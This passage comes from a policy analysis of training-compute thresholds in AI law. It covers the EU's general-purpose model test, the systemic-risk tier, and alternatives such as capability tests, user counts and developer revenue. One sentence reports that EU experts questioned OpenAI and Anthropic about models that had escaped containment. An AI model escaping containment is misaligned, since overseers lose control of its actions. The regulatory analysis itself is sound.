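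In a large group, a percentile threshold can cover too many models. It would give regulators the predictable workload Hooker expects only if developers release about as many models each year as the year before. A tenth of the 1,196 biology models is about 120, not far below the 165 models of all kinds that Kumar and Manning expect to exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If each of the 34,439 "Celebrity" variants on the sharing site Civitai counted as an image model, the top 10% of image models would include more than 3,400. If each variant were also assigned the compute of the generator it was based on, thousands would tie in the ranking.

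Missing compute figures are a bigger problem for a percentile threshold than for a fixed one. Under a fixed threshold, only developers who cross it have to report, but to find the top tenth, a regulator also needs figures for the other nine-tenths, or at least a reliable count of them. Public data would not be enough, because most biology models have no compute estimate and companies such as Midjourney typically publish no training details. The law would have to make every developer in the group report, including the small university laboratories that compute thresholds are meant to spare. A short form might be acceptable, but developers who ignored it would distort the ranking for everyone else.

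Grouping models by kind also brings back the problem of definition. Of the purely biological models in Epoch AI's 2024 review, only xTrimoPGLM exceeded 10^23 FLOP, and it came out the year after Galactica. Galactica would therefore have ranked first in training compute in 2022 if it had been classed as a biology model. It would probably have escaped attention among that year's language models, the largest of which took 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developer would have had good reason to call it a language model.

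Heim and Koessler mention another kind of moving threshold, a tenth of the compute of the largest existing model. Setting it requires only one figure, so it would work for a group with few models and would not require surveying every laboratory. Developers could also know the threshold before they began training, which is one factor California's Department of Technology must consider when it reviews the state's definition. Based on Grok 4, the general threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

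The weakness of this version is that one company can move the threshold for all the others. If xAI trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and every rival whose largest model used less compute than Grok 4 would be freed from its duties, even though its models were no safer than before.

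## Combining compute with other conditions

A law can also combine a single compute threshold with another condition, as the EU does to decide which models are general-purpose. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The condition on output excludes weather models and image classifiers, however much compute they used. But Stable Diffusion still falls below the threshold, at about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and the EU's systemic-risk tier still uses 10^25 FLOP for every kind of model.

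The effect of an extra condition depends on how the law combines it with the compute threshold. If a model has to meet both, the condition can only remove models from the rule, which reduces over-inclusion. The EU's condition on output and California's revenue test both work this way. If meeting either is enough, the condition can only add models, which reduces under-inclusion. A law needs this second kind of condition to cover a popular image generator trained with little compute.

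### The EU's test for a general-purpose model

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which is hard for a developer to check. The Commission decided it could not list all the tasks that would count, and wanted a simple test because many companies have to apply it. Its guidelines therefore give an "indicative criterion", which suggests whether a model is general-purpose but is not conclusive.

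Both parts of the test build on the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law. According to one recital, models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. Training compute reflects both model size and the amount of data, so one threshold can replace two. Another recital describes large generative models as a typical example of general-purpose AI, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

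The Commission treats language, including speech and computer code, as the best sign of generality. A model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in the Commission's view no other modality gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

The case for including image and video generators is weaker. The Commission accepts that they usually have fewer abilities and uses than language models, but argues that they suit a wide range of tasks because they can produce so many kinds of picture or film. An advertising agency and a game studio could use the same image generator for different work, but both would be making pictures. That is a narrower range than that of a chatbot that can write a contract and correct a computer program.

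Biological models do not meet the test. Evo 2 was trained with about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 22 times the threshold, but it generates DNA sequences instead of language or pictures. ViT-22B, at 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, also fails it because it only analyses images. Excluding such models makes sense if the aim is to find general models, but the EU's rules for general-purpose models are therefore unlikely to apply to a specialised biological model, however dangerous it is.

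### Narrow models above the threshold

A model that meets both parts of the test is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission illustrates this with hypothetical models, nine of which took 10^24 FLOP to train.

| Purpose of the model | Does it meet both parts of the test? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text, after training on a broad range of writing | Yes | Likely |
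| Transcribing speech | Yes, it generates text | No, if it can do little else |
| Reading text aloud | Yes, it generates speech | No, if it can do little else |
| Increasing the resolution of images | Yes, according to the Commission | No, if it can do little else |
| Filling in damaged or missing parts of images | Yes, according to the Commission | No, if it can do little else |
| Making music from text prompts and lyrics | Yes, it generates sung words | No, if it can do little else |
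| Making sound effects | Yes, it generates poor-quality speech | No, if it can do little else |
| Playing chess or video games | No | No |
| Modelling the weather or physical systems | No | No |

Six of the eight narrow models meet both the compute and output conditions, and only a judgement about their range of tasks excludes them. Without that judgement, the test would capture many models that the Commission does not want to cover. The judgement can also be difficult. A model that transcribes speech is narrow, but one that also translates and summarises the speech may not be.

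The two examples about editing images do not quite fit the Commission's wording. The test requires a model to generate images from text, but a model that sharpens a photograph starts from an image. The April 2025 draft covered any model that could generate images, and the Commission seems to have kept the old reasoning after narrowing the condition. The models in both examples are outside the rules either way, but a developer reading the guidelines could reasonably be unsure how to apply the second part of the test.

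Conversely, a model below 10^23 FLOP, or one with a different kind of output, is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The final guidelines give no example of such a model. Better algorithms should make such cases more common, at least among language models, because they let developers match older models with less compute.

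### Why the threshold rose from 10^22

In April 2025 the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, proposed the first version of the test in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*. A model would be presumed general-purpose if it could generate text or images and had taken more than 10^22 FLOP to train. This draft would have covered Stable Diffusion. The final version, published on 18 July 2025, raised the threshold tenfold to 10^23 FLOP and added speech and video to the outputs.

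The Commission based each threshold on the compute used for real models with roughly a billion parameters, but it does not name those models. The table combines the two lists.

| Reference model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | In the draft | In the final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1 billion | 3 × 10^21 | Yes | No |
| Language model | 1.1 billion | 2 × 10^22 | Yes | No |
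| Language model | 3.8 billion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Yes | Yes |
| Image generator | 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^23, later about 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| Language model | 600 million | 1.3 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| Language model | 2.6 billion | 1.5 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| Language model | 2.5 billion | 1.8 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| Language model | 1.7 billion | 3.7 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
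| Language model | 1 billion | 6.5 × 10^23 | No | Yes |

The Commission explains that the draft relied on several models below 10^23 FLOP that universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, and that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. It dropped the two smallest and added six others, which raised the median from about 5 × 10^22 to about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Training compute also depends on the amount of data. The 1.1-billion-parameter model in the draft was trained on 3 trillion tokens, or about 2,700 per parameter, while the 600-million-parameter model in the final list was trained on 36 trillion, or 60,000 per parameter. If developers keep training small models on more text, the compute typical of a billion-parameter model will keep rising, and the same reasoning would justify raising the threshold again.

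The final threshold of 10^23 FLOP doesn't match the recital about a billion parameters particularly well. The language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, while the one with 600 million is above it. A literal reading of the recital would put them the other way round. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because compute depends on the training data as well as the size of the model.

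The image generator is a borderline case. Its developers reported 200,000 hours on A100 chips, and the Commission assumes that the chips ran at 50% of a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second. That gives 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft had a higher figure because it assumed 56%. If the chips ran at less than about 46%, the total would be below the threshold. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% usual for large training runs, and at most rates in that range, the Commission's only reference image generator would fail the Commission's own test.

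Raising the threshold freed the developers of many small language models from the rules, but it also meant that Stable Diffusion was no longer covered. Of the 45 models between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP in Epoch AI's language and vision series, 36 process language.

### Three models put through the test

Stable Diffusion, Meta's Movie Gen Video and the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V2 show how the two parts of the test work together.

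| Model | Output | Training compute (FLOP) | Result of the general-purpose test | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Images from text | 6 × 10^22 | Not general-purpose, unless exceptionally general | No |
| Movie Gen Video | Video from text | 1.6 × 10^24 | General-purpose, unless its tasks are too narrow | No |
| DeepSeek-V2 | Text | 1.0 × 10^24 | Likely general-purpose | No |

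The results for the language and video models fit the Commission's reasoning, but the result for Stable Diffusion is hard to defend. The Commission includes image generators because they can make a wide range of pictures, which Stable Diffusion can also do. On the Commission's assumptions about chip speed, Stable Diffusion's 150,000 hours of training come to 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 9 × 10^22 with the component that processes the user's text. The reference image generator, at 1.08 × 10^23, is above the threshold because it trained for a third longer, which is no reason to think it can do a wider range of tasks.

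Not much depends on the result, however, because the basic duties for general-purpose models would not stop someone from making a sexual deepfake. According to the European Commission, a developer that puts such a model on the EU market must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A developer that releases a model under a genuinely free and open licence is exempt from the documentation and need not appoint a representative.

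All three models were also available or announced before the duties began. Developers whose models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### One threshold for the systemic-risk tier

The condition on output affects the systemic-risk tier only indirectly, because a model must be general-purpose to enter it. A weather model trained with 10^26 FLOP would stay outside. But Article 51 applies the same threshold of 10^25 FLOP to language models, image generators and video generators. If Google's Veo 3 was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is possible but unconfirmed, the law would presume that its capabilities were on a par with those of the most advanced models.

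Google could try to rebut that presumption, and the model's modality could matter. The Commission advises developers to support their case with details such as the model's inputs and outputs, its design and its benchmark results. A developer could argue that a video generator cannot write code or plan an experiment as leading language models can. The burden of proof is on the developer, which must meet the tier's duties while the Commission decides. The Commission will not exempt a model because of its safeguards, which it regards as a way to manage the risk and not as evidence that there is none.

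CERRE (2025), a think tank that studies regulation in Europe, criticises the Act's "unidimensional" compute thresholds as a departure from technological neutrality. The Act originally regulated AI systems according to how they are used, and lawmakers added separate rules for models after ChatGPT appeared. The term "unidimensional" fits the 10^25 threshold better than the test for general-purpose models, which is based on both compute and type of output. But including output makes that test less neutral, because it favours certain types. A rule that treats all technologies alike cannot also allow for the lower compute of image generators.

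The Commission can also add a model below 10^25 FLOP by designating it. The model must be general-purpose, and its capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this decision. The first four, set out in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of training compute (or its cost, duration or energy use), and the kinds of input and output. The other three, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy, are benchmark results and other evidence of capability, the model's reach in the EU market, and its number of registered users. The law presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the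 EU have access to the model. This settles only one criterion, and the Commission must still weigh the others.

The duties start when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. After six months the developer can ask for a reassessment, but it must give objective, detailed and new reasons. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* sets out, the Commission must also publish and update a list of the models in the tier, while protecting trade secrets.

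Designation suits a language model such as DeepSeek-R1, which took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP but may be more capable than older models above the threshold. It suits Stable Diffusion much less well, because the Commission would first have to find that the model was exceptionally general despite its low compute, and then show that it had an equivalent impact. The user criteria would help little in showing impact, because people who download a model and run it at home need not register with its developer.

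The kind of risk is another obstacle. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the EU's code of practice narrows systemic risk further to four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A fake recording of a head of state might count as manipulation, but a sexual deepfake of a private individual probably would not.

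### The EU's rules since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and neither threshold appears to have changed since. The Commission's online text of Article 51, based on the consolidated Act of 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25 and links to the guidelines. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended other parts of the Act in July, did not change Article 51.

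In April, before enforcement began, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 2023 threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models by the end of 2026. A higher threshold would keep the tier closer to the most advanced models, but frequent changes would make it harder for developers to predict which rules will apply to them.

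In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose handling this with regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. With a fixed timetable, developers would at least know when a change might come. Article 51 requires an update only "when necessary", which leaves the timing to the Commission.

The Commission has so far concentrated on safety incidents. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The scientific panel contributed questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. The panel's experts took up their posts only in June. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes early work on model tests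 and the main kinds of risk, but does not mention a designation or a new threshold.

The compute figures may need more scrutiny. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. The guidelines already require developers to document how they estimated their compute, but an outsider would need chip records or similar evidence to check the estimate.

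### Capabilities, users and the size of the developer

Other conditions differ most in when a regulator can measure them. A law that imposes duties before training cannot use a fact available only after release.

| Condition | When it can be measured | Does it work across modalities? | Current law or 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of output | Before training | Yes, but regulators must choose the outputs | EU guidelines |
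| Capability tests | After training, though developers can make forecasts | Only if the tests measure the same danger | EU systemic-risk tier; Center for Data Innovation's proposal |
| Number of users | After release | Yes, but poorly for downloadable models | EU criteria for designation |
| Developer's revenue | Before training | Yes | California, New York and Illinois; a US House draft; Anthropic's proposal |
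| Research spending | Before training | Yes | Anthropic's proposal |
| Index of several measures | When the last of its measures is available | Only if the scores are comparable | Hooker's proposal; the EU's criteria for designation are similar |

Capability tests come closest to what most of these laws are meant to measure. In the Center for Data Innovation's article, Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues that compute thresholds such as 10^26 have no strong technical basis. Developers can use a large model to produce a smaller one with many of the same abilities, and newer reasoning models use much of their compute when they answer questions, which training compute doesn't include. She wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, define frontier models by capabilities relevant to the risks and update the definition regularly.

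In principle, the EU's systemic-risk tier already depends on a model's capabilities, which are presumed when its training compute passes a threshold. In practice, capability tests are hard to turn into a legal definition. The EU AI Office's 2025 draft guidelines called benchmarks "still too immature" to identify general-purpose models reliably, and the Office wanted a criterion that small developers could check easily. The final guidelines leave open the option of using benchmarks later. Developers who dispute a model's classification can submit forecasts of its results before training ends, but these are weaker evidence than tests of the finished model.

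Comparing models across modalities requires testing them for the same danger, because a score for recognising photographs and a score for writing software have no common scale. A regulator could test whether an image generator and a chatbot can each give a novice usable instructions for making a toxin, much as OpenAI did when it had an image model draw its answers to biology questions. Such a test would work for multimodal models, but it would not detect the danger of sexual deepfakes, which would need a separate test.

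The number of users is a better measure than compute for harms that grow with a model's popularity. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose a way to measure a model's reach so that regulators can classify models by it. Their example is bias, which becomes a systemic risk when many people use the same model. Regulators can count the users of a model in any modality, without a theory of how compute relates to danger.

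But a count of users comes too late for duties that should apply before release. It is also unreliable for models that people can copy, because downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Companies can count accounts on their own services much more easily, so a user threshold would work better for OpenAI's image generators than for Stable Diffusion.

A developer's revenue is known before training, and auditors already check it. The main example of a revenue condition is California's $500 million test. New York's amended law, Illinois's law and the Great American AI Act (a bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives) use California's definition, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Anthropic's proposal accepts research spending as an alternative to revenue, which would also cover companies that invest heavily before they earn much.

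Both measures describe the company rather than the model. They protect small businesses from costs they cannot afford, but they do not identify a dangerous model from a small developer. A revenue test would have exempted CompVis, the university group behind Stable Diffusion, and would exempt everyone who makes variants of the model at home. It could cover a large company's image generator only if the law did not also require a high level of compute.

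A financial condition can duplicate a compute threshold. In addition to its compute threshold, New York's law required a model to have cost at least $100 million in compute, until amendments in March 2026 removed that condition. On Clark's assumptions, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $104 million, so the two conditions would have covered almost the same models. As chips became cheaper, the cost condition would have exempted more and more models above 10^26 FLOP.

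Hooker's index would combine several measures into one score, which regulators would use to select the riskiest models each year. A model trained with little compute could then rank highly because of its users or its abilities. The EU's seven criteria for designation are similar but have no weights, so the Commission can decide how much each one matters in each case. This makes its decisions harder to predict than the results of a published formula, but a formula would require someone to choose the weights.

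Suppose an index uses only compute and popularity. The compute score rises from 0 at 10^22 FLOP to 1 at 10^26, gaining 0.25 for every factor of ten. Stable Diffusion scores 0.19, and Aramco Metabrain, the Saudi language model at about 10^25 FLOP, scores 0.75. Suppose their popularity scores are 0.9 and 0.1. With equal weights, Stable Diffusion ranks higher, 0.55 to 0.43. If compute has three-quarters of the weight, Aramco Metabrain ranks higher, 0.59 to 0.37.

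The order changes when compute has about 59% of the weight. The right weight depends on whether the regulator is more concerned about the harm a model already does or about abilities that nobody has yet tested, so no measurement can show whether it is above or below that figure.
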